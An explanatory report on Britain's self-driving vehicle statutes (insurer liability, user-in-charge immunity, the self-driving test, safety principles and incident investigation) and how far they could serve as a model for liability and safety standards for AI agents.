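# The UK's self-driving vehicle law as a model for regulating AI agents

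## How Britain regulates self-driving vehicles

Great Britain has two statutes on self-driving vehicles, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 (the 2018 Act) and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (the 2024 Act). Some researchers argue that together they offer a template for regulating AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions for a user without constant supervision. The argument rests on five features of the law: insurers are the first to pay the victims of a self-driving accident; a named company is responsible to the regulator for how the vehicle drives; the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how it drives; ministers judge safety against principles that Parliament has approved; and public authorities monitor the vehicles in use and investigate what goes wrong.

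### Why road law needed changing

The older law was written for human drivers. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, careless and dangerous driving are offences committed by a person, and compulsory motor insurance covers a person's liability to others. Both rules are hard to apply when software steers and the person no longer watches the road. If the car overtook recklessly, a court would have to convict someone who was not driving or convict no one. An injured cyclist would normally claim against a negligent driver and collect from that driver's insurer. Without a negligent driver, the cyclist might have to prove that a manufacturer's software was faulty, which is slow and expensive. At worst, the result is a liability gap, where an AI system causes harm and no person or company is legally responsible.

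Parliament dealt with compensation first. The 2018 Act makes the insurer pay when an insured vehicle on the transport secretary's official list causes an accident while driving itself. The Act did not change the criminal law or give any company a continuing duty to keep the vehicles safe. Also in 2018, the government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend law reforms, to review the remaining legal issues. The commissions held three consultations and published a joint report in 2022.

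The 2024 Act received royal assent on 20 May 2024 and "largely reflects" the Law Commissions' recommendations, according to its official explanatory notes. It leaves the earlier statute in place but, once fully in force, will replace the official list with a system of authorisation. Insurers will remain liable for the vehicles that ministers authorise.

### Three legal roles and two journeys

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides the responsibilities a driver would normally have among three parties. The authorised self-driving entity is the company that puts a vehicle forward for authorisation and answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who can take control but is not driving while the self-driving feature is on. The no-user-in-charge operator is a licensed company that oversees journeys on which nobody in the vehicle has to be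 ready to take over. Regulations under the Act must aim to ensure that both kinds of company are of good repute, in good financial standing and competent to do the job. A public register will record which company answers for each authorised vehicle.

Suppose a private car has an authorised self-driving feature for motorways. The owner drives from home to the slip road with all the ordinary duties of a driver. On the motorway the owner switches the feature on and becomes the user-in-charge. From then on the owner need not watch the road, and the authorised self-driving entity (perhaps the manufacturer) is responsible for the driving. The authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the feature meets the legal test, and how a person switches it on and off.

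Some miles later the car approaches its exit, beyond which the feature cannot operate. It issues a transition demand, a signal that the user-in-charge must take over within a set time. Ministers must set the requirements so that anyone who could lawfully sit in that seat, including people with disabilities, can perceive the signal and has enough time to prepare. The car must keep driving safely and legally until the period ends, and then give a further alert. If the owner takes the wheel, they become the driver again. If they have fallen asleep, the car must still deal safely with the situation, for instance by stopping.

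A robotaxi passenger has no legal role in the driving. An authorised self-driving entity, which might be the firm that wrote the driving software, is still responsible if the car runs a red light. The no-user-in-charge operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey, such as a car stuck at a closed road or a passenger who falls ill. Nothing in the licensing provisions stops one company from holding both positions. A firm that wants to carry passengers can also apply, under a separate part of the Act, for a permit that exempts the service from taxi, private hire and bus legislation.

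AI agents involve similar parties. One company builds the system (the developer), an organisation puts it to work (the deployer) and somebody gives it tasks (the user). The duties may not fit AI agents as neatly as the labels do.

### The self-driving test and its single line

Everything above depends on the vehicle passing the self-driving test in section 1 of the 2024 Act. A vehicle passes if someone has designed or adapted it with the intention that a feature will let it travel autonomously, and if the feature is in fact capable of doing so safely and legally. Each of those adverbs has a definition:

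- A vehicle travels *autonomously* when its equipment, and no individual, controls its motion, and when no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving".
- It travels *safely* if it does so to "an acceptably safe standard", which ministers judge with particular regard to a statement of safety principles.
- It travels *legally* if the risk that it will commit a traffic infraction is acceptably low.

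Ministers apply the test to particular locations and circumstances, so the same car could pass on a dry motorway and fail in a city centre. The car must be "acceptably" safe and law-abiding, not perfectly so, and the transport secretary has wide discretion to decide what is acceptable.

Engineers more often describe automation on SAE International's six-level scale, which runs from none to full. The 2024 Act does not use that scale or shift liability gradually from driver to company as automation increases. In a given place and set of conditions, a feature either passes the self-driving test or counts as driver assistance, in which case the human remains the driver however much of the steering the software does. The Department for Transport no longer refers to levels, as a London City Hall report notes, and relies instead on the Law Commissions' concept of the user-in-charge. The Act sorts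 authorised features into two modes, one with a user-in-charge and one without. The mode determines who has duties during the journey, but both modes count as self-driving.

The Law Commissions wanted a single line for practical reasons. People are bad at watching a machine that almost never errs, because their attention drifts and they react late. An intermediate category, in which a person could look away but would still be blamed for failing to notice a hazard, would require vigilance that people cannot sustain. It would also leave motorists unsure of their legal position. With a single line, the authorisation determines in advance whether a person is responsible for the driving.

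The legal line between driver assistance and self-driving disadvantages drivers whose cars fall just short of self-driving. A very capable assistance system makes it easy for drivers to stop paying attention, but they still bear full legal responsibility, and the 2024 Act gives them no new protection. Using the same design for AI agents would create the same problem, since many users are nominally approving each step an agent takes but in practice accept most steps with little scrutiny.

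Britain also restricts how vehicles are advertised, because motorists can only follow the rules if they know whether their car legally counts as self-driving. Part 4 of the 2024 Act contains two offences for businesses. Under section 78, a business may not use restricted terms to promote a vehicle to end-users in Great Britain unless the vehicle has the proper legal status. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) lists the eight terms that ministers chose: "driverless", "self-driving", "drive itself", "drive autonomously", and "automated" and "autonomous", each alone or followed by "driving". A manufacturer can still advertise "autonomous emergency braking", because the phrase describes one function and does not suggest that the whole car drives itself.

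The second offence, in section 79, covers business communications likely to confuse end-users about whether an unauthorised vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally, whatever words they use. A business that only passes on someone else's advertisement has a defence if it neither made nor supplied the product and had no reason to suspect an offence. Morgan Lewis' *New restrictions on advertising self-driving vehicles in the UK* (2026) explains that the new rules respond to concern that drivers misunderstand what a vehicle can do or rely too heavily on its automated features.

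In November 2026, Tesla renamed its driver-assistance system in Europe from "Full Self-Driving" to "Tesla Assisted Driving", as Salisbury (2026) reported in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*. The German transport minister had called the old name "misleading", and Tesla wanted votes for approval across the European Union. The change therefore cannot be attributed to the British offences, although the old name contains one of the eight British terms.

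### What is in force in December 2026

Much of this law is not yet in force. The 2018 Act is in force, but only the general provisions of the 2024 Act took effect when Parliament passed it. Section 99 lets ministers choose when the rest takes effect, and so far they have started only peripheral parts of the scheme.

Two modest changes to road traffic law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* (2026). One extends the offence of tampering with a vehicle to self-driving equipment and the software stored in it. The other adds software to the legal definition of a vehicle part. A bigger change came on 15 May 2026, when most of Part 5 of the Act took effect, including the permit scheme for automated passenger services. The provisions not yet in force include the civil sanctions for breaking the scheme's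 rules. Permits can last up to five years, but the first pilot permits will last roughly 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary of the government's consultation response (2026). Operators have been able to apply to join the pilot since 22 May.

Part 1, the core of the Act, is not yet in force. It contains the self-driving test, authorisation, the authorised self-driving entity and the licensing of no-user-in-charge operators. The user-in-charge's immunity applies only to authorised vehicles, so it cannot protect anyone yet. Ministers still need to make detailed regulations (secondary legislation), and they cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement of safety principles. The government consulted on a draft of that statement between 17 June and 9 September 2026. It also held a call for evidence on approval, data, enforcement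 and incident investigation, which closed in March, but had not responded to it by late July, according to Simmons & Simmons.

The marketing offences do not apply yet either. The regulations listing the eight terms take effect on 7 January 2027, and in July Simmons & Simmons listed the commencement of Part 4 as a step still to come.

The government aims to implement the whole Act in 2027, according to the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* (2025). Telematics Wire's *UK: Driverless cars delayed until 2027* (2025) specifies the second half of that year and reports that the previous government had projected 2026. The schedule is tight because consultation on the draft principles ended only recently.

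The "Automated Vehicles Bill" described in *UK Automated Vehicles Bill and Autonomous Taxi* (Wilson, 2026) is probably the 2024 Act, which went by that name until royal assent, rather than a new statute. The trade article, written in September, says the bill would put Britain at the front of the robotaxi business. It gives no bill number or date of introduction, and its description fits the 2024 Act. Simmons & Simmons' July list of pending steps contains only measures under the existing Act.

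### The services in London

Londoners can already pay to ride in a car driven by software, but the service does not depend on the new law. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying passengers on 3 September 2026, in cars that Transport for London (TfL) licensed as private hire vehicles, the same category as minicabs. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that this route requires a licensed driver to sit in the driver's seat, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the whole journey. According to the London Assembly's transport chair, TfL's approval covers up to 15 vehicles on a one-year trial.

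Under the statutory definition, these cars do not travel autonomously, because an individual is monitoring them with a view to immediate intervention. Legally, the arrangement is driver assistance with a professional driver. It can provide some evidence about Wayve's software on London streets, but almost none about whether an authorised self-driving entity responds well to a regulator or whether users-in-charge take over in time.

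The other London projects are at an earlier stage. Freenow, owned by the American ride-hailing company Lyft, and Apollo Go, the robotaxi arm of China's Baidu, started tests in the borough of Brent on 28 July with safety operators on board. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers* (2026) reported in November that the companies expect to offer public rides in 2027 but have not said whether those will be driverless.

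A firm that wants to remove the driver needs one of the new permits, which the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency handles for the transport secretary. In London it also needs consent from Transport for London (TfL). According to Popa, no operator in the city had completed even the first stage of the application by 4 September. In *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, Kersley (2026) blamed the delay on technical trouble, infighting at TfL and a power struggle in City Hall.

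The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found in October that no fully autonomous passenger service had yet launched in Europe. The committee was also not convinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's complex roads. It sees the current permits as an interim arrangement for small trials, and wants Transport for London to control permits and fleet sizes once the full regulations take effect. Any driverless pilot that starts before then would have no authorised self-driving entity responsible for it.

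Britain has almost no experience of operating this system. Ministers have not authorised any vehicle under the 2024 Act or licensed any operator of journeys without a user-in-charge, and no motorist has yet needed the new immunity. The law was carefully prepared over several years of consultation, but people who recommend it as a model for AI agents have no record of how it performs after a serious crash.

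## Who answers when the machine causes harm

British law treats compensation and punishment as separate questions. The 2018 Act deals with compensation, and the 2024 Act will deal with punishment once its main provisions are in force. Some researchers who recommend these laws as a model for regulating AI agents have not clearly separated the two.

### The insurer pays first

Section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer strictly liable, so the victim does not have to show that anyone was careless. The person in the driving seat can claim too. One policy must cover both the human driver and the self-driving system, so two insurers cannot each insist that the other should pay.

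Victims would have fared badly if Parliament had left them to sue the manufacturer. Goudkamp's *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* gives three reasons: a victim might not know which company in a corporate group was responsible, that company might be overseas, and product liability claims in Britain seldom succeed. Most motor claims are also for small sums, and Morgan's *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents* points out that nobody can afford expert evidence about software to recover the cost of a minor collision.

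The insurer is liable for death, personal injury and property damage, with property claims capped at £1.2 million. It is not liable for damage to the self-driving vehicle itself or for pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage. That last exclusion matters little for vehicles but a great deal for AI agents.

A victim who was partly to blame receives less, as in an ordinary claim. A cyclist riding at night without lights, for example, might lose a share of the damages. The calculation is awkward because the court must weigh the cyclist's fault against that of an insurer that has done nothing wrong. Goudkamp calls these provisions "nothing short of an embarrassment" for their complexity. The person in charge of the vehicle recovers nothing if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when that was not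 appropriate.

The other exception lets a policy exclude or limit cover for an insured person who makes prohibited changes to the software, or who fails to install an update that they knew, or ought to have known, was safety-critical. An update is safety-critical only if the vehicle would be unsafe without it. The insurer must still pay an injured bystander, but the policy can let the insurer reclaim the money from the insured person responsible. Apart from these software cases, the 2018 Act prevents insurers from limiting or excluding their liability.

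Victims of uninsured self-driving vehicles are less protected. Goudkamp and Morgan both write that the owner is liable if there is no insurance, but section 2(2) makes the owner liable only where the ordinary duty to insure does not apply to the vehicle. When they wrote, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured drivers, had no agreement covering uninsured self-driving vehicles.

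After settling a claim, the insurer can recover the money from anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as another driver or the manufacturer. But section 5 gives the insurer no new grounds to sue. It must still prove negligence or a defective product, which is difficult and which the victim does not have to do under the Act. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to "goods", which may not include software delivered over the air. Producers also have a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time would not have revealed the defect.

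Insurers are better able than a cyclist to fight such cases because they can pay experts, combine claims and choose a favourable test case. They can also charge more to insure models that crash often. Even so, Morgan expects the loss to stay with the insurer in most accidents that the vehicle itself causes, and Goudkamp suspects that insurers will mainly pursue the drivers of other cars. If they are right, the public will pay for faulty driving software through motor premiums, often with no contribution from the companies that wrote it.

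### Immunity for the user, penalties for the company

Under section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a user-in-charge does not commit an offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. This protection can continue after they take the wheel. If the car hands over control while heading too fast into a bend, the user-in-charge is not guilty of what follows unless their own driving falls below a careful and competent standard. For other purposes they still count as the driver, so they must be sober and hold a licence.

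The immunity ends when a transition demand expires. A user who has not taken over by then is responsible for the driving again, except for an offence caused by the car failing to deal safely with an unresponsive user. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, walking away from a badly parked car, or tampering with the equipment so that it operates where it should not. The Act also makes it an offence to use a self-driving vehicle that is in an obviously dangerous state, punishable by up to life imprisonment if someone dies.

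The accused must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. Few motorists could prove this without data from the car.

Parliament created the "traffic infraction", which is anything the vehicle does in self-driving mode that would be an offence, or incur a penalty charge, if a person were in control. The driving offence itself does not pass to the authorised self-driving entity. In deciding whether an infraction has occurred, the regulator must assume that nothing can be proved about the hypothetical driver's state of mind, so nobody has to decide whether software can be reckless.

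After an infraction, ministers can order the authorised entity to prevent a repetition, make it compensate road users or fine it. They can also suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation, which for a manufacturer may be worse than a fine. If the infraction was wholly the fault of a no-user-in-charge operator, ministers cannot impose the orders or the fine on the authorised entity.

The main crimes a company can commit under the Act are giving the regulator false safety information and withholding safety information from it. Senior managers who agree to the deception are also guilty. If the offence contributes to a death or serious injury, the maximum sentence is 14 years.

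### The case for extending the model to AI agents

The fullest argument for transferring these rules is in *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief published by Interface, a European think tank, in cooperation with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. The brief starts from the premise that liability should follow control, because the party in control is best able to prevent harm, and argues that control moves from users to developers as agents become more autonomous. A user who approves every step can catch a mistake, but one who sets a broad goal and lets the agent work alone depends on the developer's safeguards.

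Interface therefore proposes five levels of agent autonomy, based on how general the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and how freely it can access external tools such as the web.

| Level | How the agent works | Who mainly bears liability |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Performs narrow tasks under close supervision | The user |
| 3 | Makes more decisions, with the user still clearly in charge | The user, with some responsibility moving to developers |
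| 4 | Acts with less user control but within built-in checks, such as sign-off for payments | Increasingly the developers |
| 5 | Pursues open-ended tasks with minimal human intervention | Developers and providers, perhaps under strict liability |

The scale is meant mainly to help courts decide what reasonable care requires of each party. Interface also expects it to change what companies build. If level 5 agents carried heavier liability, developers would have a reason to offer level 3 or 4 agents with explicit control points.

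Two of the brief's proposals come from the vehicle regime. Under specialised insurance, insurers would pay victims promptly and then reclaim the money from the responsible party. Developers would also have to log what agents decide and when control passes between agent and user. Without such a log, insurers would struggle to recover anything, which is already a worry with self-driving cars.

Robots are an intermediate case, since they act in the physical world as cars do but may run on the same general-purpose AI as software agents. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) calls on policymakers to define an equivalent of the authorised self-driving entity for robots. It asks whether the software developer, the original manufacturer or the person who gave the last instruction should be responsible when a company installs a new AI model in an old robot. A designated company would settle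 that in advance. But it concedes that the role was probably easier to create for cars, which were already regulated, and that care robots and teaching robots have no similar foundation.

### Where the brief departs from the statutes

Interface's brief wrongly states that both Acts classify vehicles by level of autonomy, and the error affects its argument. Morgan recounts that Parliament considered using SAE International's levels in the 2018 Act but rejected them as too imprecise. The 2024 Act relies on a single test of whether a vehicle is self-driving. The British precedent therefore supports moving responsibility away from a user who is no longer in control, but not moving it in steps as autonomy increases.

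A gradual scale might still suit AI agents better, because the single line leaves some victims without compensation. In Goudkamp's example, the technology fails in a car that still needs a human monitor, the monitor has no time to react, and the car hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian has no claim under the 2018 Act, because the car was not legally driving itself, and none against the monitor, who was not at fault. A court using Interface's scale could give some weight to the developer's share of control. But users would not know their legal position until a court had ruled, whereas motorists under the British system know theirs beforehand.

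The brief also states that the manufacturer or software developer is "directly liable for offences" resulting from how the vehicle drives. This is wrong, or at best very loose, because the company faces regulatory sanctions and nobody is convicted of the driving offence. Perlo and colleagues make a similar mistake when they write that the authorised entity and the operator assume legal liability in the driver's place, but the insurer pays compensation whether or not the authorised entity did anything wrong.

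A third mistake reverses the meaning of "user-in-charge." In the 2024 Act, the user-in-charge is the person who has the immunity. Interface writes that users are liable under the Act when they are "in charge" of the vehicle, and by analogy it assigns liability to the users of lower-level agents.

### A cyclist and a misdirected payment

If the 2024 Act were fully in force and a car in self-driving mode ran a red light, breaking a cyclist's wrist and wrecking the bicycle, the cyclist would claim from the car's insurer. The cyclist would have to show only that the car caused the accident while driving itself. The insurer would pay for the wrist and the bicycle, then decide whether suing the manufacturer was worth the cost. The user-in-charge would have committed no driving offence. The regulator would look up the authorised self-driving entity in a public register and could fine it or order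 it to correct the software.

Suppose a bakery uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. One firm built the underlying model, a second adapted it into a purchasing product, and the bakery connected the product to its bank account. The agent reads an email containing false bank details and sends £40,000 to a stranger instead of the flour mill.

The bakery still owes the mill its money, so the mill has an ordinary contract claim. The bakery has lost £40,000 and may never find the stranger. It can try to claim under its contract with the second firm, but that contract may well limit the firm's liability. The bakery probably has no contract with the model's developer, and English negligence law seldom allows a claim for pure economic loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant.

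No register names a company responsible for the agent's conduct. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Either software firm might owe the bakery a duty of care, or neither might. The Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) describes the same uncertainty when a hospital uses a diagnostic system that several companies helped build. The hospital can stop using the system but had little say in its design, while the firm that prepared the training data greatly influenced the system but has no contact with patients.

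The law also requires motorists to insure their cars, but it doesn't require insurance for connecting an agent to a bank account. Even if Parliament extended the 2018 Act to software word for word, the bakery would receive nothing, because its loss is purely economic. A scheme for agents that make purchases would have to cover financial loss, which insurers might find hard to price because a single flaw in a widely used model could misdirect thousands of payments in an afternoon.

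Transition demands might work better for the bakery than for the car. An agent that is unsure about new bank details can hold the payment and ask. If nobody replies, it can keep waiting, usually with little harm, whereas a car has to find somewhere safe to stop. The harder problem, as in this example, is an agent that is confident but wrong and never asks.

### Objections to copying the model

Different companies may supply a self-driving car's body, software, training data and updates, which makes it hard to assign responsibility, as it is with AI agents. British law designates one responsible company in advance, so the regulator can act without first untangling each company's contribution. Interface suggests instead that the upstream companies should often be jointly responsible, so that a victim could sue without first working out which of them made the mistake.

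Designation works for cars because a company must apply to have its vehicle authorised, but agents have no such authorisation process. For the bakery's agent, the second firm seems the natural one to designate, since it chose the model and sold the finished product. However, it would need strong contractual rights against the developer, or it would pay for faults it cannot inspect or repair.

Interface also sees a risk in its own proposal. If less control always means less liability, users may deploy the most autonomous agents carelessly, believing that they are "off the hook". It therefore argues that users should keep a duty to choose and oversee agents sensibly. The vehicle statutes are more useful here than Interface acknowledges, because they protect users but still require them to install safety-critical updates, and forbid them to tamper with the system or set off in an obviously dangerous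 vehicle. The bakery might similarly have to keep its agent updated and set a payment limit. It would still have a heavier burden than a motorist, who can rely on the government's authorisation when choosing a car.

Heavy liability might also drive out small developers. Interface reports that some scholars fear this, but that conclusive evidence is limited and liability could equally encourage research into safety. Having insurers pay victims softens the effect, because a small firm does not face every victim directly. But if insurers rarely recover the money from developers, as Morgan predicts for cars, developers also have less reason to be careful. Leaving insurance out would be worse. Blycha and colleagues argue that strict liability for those who deploy agents would impede their use if deployers had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. The authorised-entity role also burdens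 small firms, since the 2024 Act requires good financial standing.

The most basic objection is that special rules for one kind of machine are arbitrary. Pedestrians must prove fault if an ordinary car injures them, but not if a self-driving car causes the same injuries. Goudkamp objects that this difference in treatment depends on luck. Morgan adds that stricter liability discourages people from adopting self-driving cars even when they are as safe as human drivers, and suggests considering strict liability for both kinds of car. One reply is that the unfairness will fade as self-driving cars replace conventional ones, though Goudkamp expects that to take decades. Another is that generous compensation may help the public accept a new technology.

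The objection is harder to answer for AI agents. If a clerk and an agent may both pay invoices in the same office, it would be strange if the bakery could claim for the agent's mistake but not the clerk's.

### Which gaps need filling

AI systems have no legal personality, so a victim cannot sue them. The Law Commission sees a risk of liability gaps as these systems become more autonomous. One of its examples is a domestic robot that passes every test and then injures a baby while cleaning. A court might well find that an injury of this kind was foreseeable, but the family might still have no negligence claim against anyone if the companies involved took all reasonable precautions.

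Criminal law can fail in a similar way. The Commission imagines a company whose AI system writes to investors without supervision and learns that false statements persuade them to invest. The relevant offence requires knowledge or recklessness, which perhaps nobody at the company had. The traffic infraction was designed for this sort of problem, since it lets a regulator respond to what the system did without finding that anyone had a guilty mind.

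The Commission makes no proposals for reform, and it warns against assuming that every liability gap needs filling. People also cause plenty of harm for which no one is liable. The case for filling a particular gap depends on whether it is unsatisfactory, given the purposes of imposing liability.

Parliament had a good reason to act on self-driving cars, because automation would have taken away the cyclist's claim against a careless driver. Whether the bakery loses a similar claim by using an AI agent depends on whom the agent replaced. If the bakery's own clerk had paid the wrong account, the bakery would normally have borne the loss, so replacing the clerk takes away very little. If the agent replaced an outside bookkeeper, the bakery has lost a claim against a professional who probably carried insurance. The case for an insurer-first scheme is strongest for people who never chose to deal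 with an agent and who would have had a claim if a human had done the same work.

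## Setting a safety standard and checking it in use

Compensation and penalties come after the harm. The 2024 Act also aims to keep unsafe vehicles off the road and to catch faults that testing missed. To do both, ministers need a standard to judge the vehicles against.

### Careful and competent, not average

Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires ministers to write the statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads should be safer with them than without them. Both aims describe results, whereas a technical rule might require a particular sensor or the ability to detect a pedestrian at 80 metres. Under the Act, engineers can choose their own methods as long as the car drives well enough.

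Besides meeting this standard, every vehicle needs type approval, which is a check against technical requirements. A planned UN regulation on automated driving would add checks on how the manufacturer tests its system and manages safety. It would also require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is free from unreasonable risk.

"Careful and competent" is a stricter standard than "average" because the average includes crashes by drivers who were drunk, distracted or careless. In 2022 the Law Commissions reported on three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and a level safer overall than the average driver. Consultation respondents agreed only that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, so the commissions left the choice to ministers.

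The government published its draft in June 2026 in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles*. It chose the lowest level the Act allows, "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers. The Department for Transport argues against going higher on the grounds that nobody has a measurable definition of a higher standard, the UN regulation uses the same benchmark, and extra requirements would delay vehicles that could save lives.

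### Ten principles and no number

Under the draft's ten principles, a self-driving vehicle should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. anticipate hazards and respond to them;
4. adapt to road and weather conditions;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group;
7. interact safely with other road users, especially those most at risk in a collision;
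8. respond safely to the emergency services;
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design;
10. suit the territory where it will operate.

The tenth principle also covers evidence. A company that compares its vehicle with human drivers should use data on sober, attentive and law-abiding British drivers in similar places, so beating a crash rate that includes drunk drivers would not be enough.

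Most of these principles describe behaviour, although the Act's two aims describe results. The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results, some police forces' collision records are unreliable, and crash figures arrive only after ministers have made their decision. The department reasons instead that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers.

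That is plausible but unproven. A driving examiner can infer a lot from a short test because people who handle a roundabout well usually handle other junctions well too. Software may not generalise this way. According to the official summary of responses to the government's 2025 call for evidence, also titled *Automated vehicles*, some respondents warned that self-driving vehicles might be consistently wrong in certain situations.

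The call for evidence drew 80 responses, which were divided on the standard. Critics called it unambitious for machines that never get tired, and thought it implied accepting the current number of road deaths. Supporters considered it realistic. One respondent feared that a higher standard would produce cars that other road users find too cautious. Some respondents also objected that regulators would rely too heavily on safety cases written by manufacturers.

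Industry bodies have asked for more detail in the 2026 draft. ITS UK, the transport technology association, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but wants clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) reports the Institute of the Motor Industry's objection that the draft sets no competence requirements for the people who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. Their competence matters because a badly aligned sensor could make a well-designed car dangerous.

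### From authorisation to withdrawal

Once Part 1 of the Act is in force, the manufacturer of the motorway car described earlier will apply for authorisation. If the feature passes the self-driving test, ministers can authorise a single car or every car of the same type. The authorisation takes effect when ministers enter it in the public register.

The authorised self-driving entity must then ensure the car continues to pass the test. Ministers can attach conditions, for example about software updates. They can also require the company to collect data and share them with public authorities or private businesses such as insurers, but they must specify the purpose. Anyone who receives the data and uses them for an unauthorised purpose commits an offence.

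Ministers must monitor the whole fleet and publish a yearly report on how well it performs, including how well it meets the safety principles. They must also make arrangements to spot individual incidents that might justify enforcement and to find out what caused them. They can make police forces and councils report incidents, order a company to hand over information, and require it to make staff available for questioning, even staff based abroad. If the company refuses, a magistrate can issue a search warrant.

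If the data show that the car follows other vehicles too closely in heavy rain, ministers could order the company to correct the software by a certain date, and fine it for each day it is late. They could also change the authorisation so that it no longer covers heavy rain, or suspend or withdraw it. They can suspend an authorisation on suspicion alone while they investigate. An owner who could not reasonably have known about the suspension keeps the immunity from prosecution.

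### Telling the regulator the truth

The company holds much of the evidence about a vehicle's safety, so giving the regulator false safety information, or withholding safety information from it, is a crime even if nobody is hurt. The offence covers companies seeking authorisation as well as those that have it. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, but the company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

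Information is relevant to safety if it would affect a reasonable observer's assessment of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. The maximum sentence is five years. Ministers can also require the company to nominate someone to be responsible for its information, and that person is guilty too unless they can show the same diligence.

The 14-year maximum sentence for cases involving death or serious injury applies only if the missing information is connected to the crash. Suppose a company submits test results but leaves out those showing that its car often fails to detect motorcyclists at dusk. The company could be guilty of the more serious offence if the car later kills a motorcyclist at dusk, but only of the basic offence if the car kills a pedestrian at noon because of an unrelated fault.

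### Inspectors who do not assign blame

The threat of punishment can discourage engineers from discussing their mistakes. The Act therefore provides for inspectors whose purpose in investigating incidents is to learn what caused them and how to reduce the risk. Establishing blame or liability is "no part of that purpose". Britain already investigates air, rail and marine accidents in this way.

Inspectors can examine near misses as well as crashes. They can demand evidence, search premises and interview a witness before the police do. An inspector's report may include findings from which readers could infer blame, but it may not express an opinion about blame. The Act leaves the question of whether courts can use the reports as evidence to later regulations. If courts can use them, engineers may be less frank with inspectors.

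The department describes the inspectors' role as independent. However, they are civil servants appointed by the transport secretary, who also authorises the vehicles. An inspector might have to report that a minister's decision contributed to a death.

Many respondents to the 2025 call for evidence supported no-blame investigations. Most of those who discussed incident reporting wanted companies to report near misses, which can reveal a fault before it kills anyone. Others wanted Britain to require nothing beyond the planned UN rules because they were wary of duplication.

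### Six hundred million miles

A simple calculation shows why the department avoided a numerical target. If fatal accidents happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the probability that a fleet drives *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). When a fleet has done so, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *r* that makes this probability 5%. Solving e^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *rn* ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

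Great Britain has recently had roughly 1,600 road deaths a year over some 330 billion vehicle miles, or about 5 deaths per billion miles. A fleet would have to drive 600 million miles without a fatal accident to bring the upper bound down to that rate. If each car covered 50,000 miles a year, this would take 800 years with fifteen cars, the maximum in the Wayve trial in London, and 12 years with a thousand. The comparison is rough because one accident can kill several people or involve several vehicles.

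The test is also hard to pass. A fleet as safe as human drivers would expect three fatal accidents in 600 million miles and would have only a 5% chance of having none. Even a fleet ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time. The figure of 5 per billion covers all drivers. If careful and competent drivers cause half as many deaths per mile, the required distance doubles to 1.2 billion miles.

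Injuries and insurance claims are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. The consultation paper cites research by the American robotaxi company Waymo covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Waymo reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. But both results come from one company's cars on American roads, and Waymo supplied the data for the insurance study. The results also provide little evidence about deaths. Even if nobody had died in those 56.7 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would have been about 53 per billion miles, more than ten times the British average.

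### What to count for an AI agent

A human benchmark needs a unit of exposure, a person to compare with and a harm to count. All three are available for driving, but at least one is often missing for AI agents.

| System | Unit of exposure | Human baseline | Harm to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Miles driven | Careful and competent drivers on similar roads | Deaths, injuries and collisions |
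| Coding agent | Changes to software, grouped by the damage they could do | Careful engineers whose colleagues review their work | Outages, lost data and security flaws |
| General personal assistant | No obvious single unit | A different professional for each task, or the user | Lost money, leaked secrets, missed deadlines and bad advice |

Gathering enough evidence might be easier for a coding agent than for a car. Suppose careful engineers cause a serious outage once in every 10,000 changes. By the same formula, an agent would need to make 30,000 changes without an outage to show that it is at least as safe, and a widely used agent could do that quickly. But the formula assumes that failures are independent, and copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. An attacker who discovered how to mislead one copy could mislead thousands. Some harms also take a long time to appear.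 For example, an agent's record can look clean for years until someone finds a security flaw it introduced.

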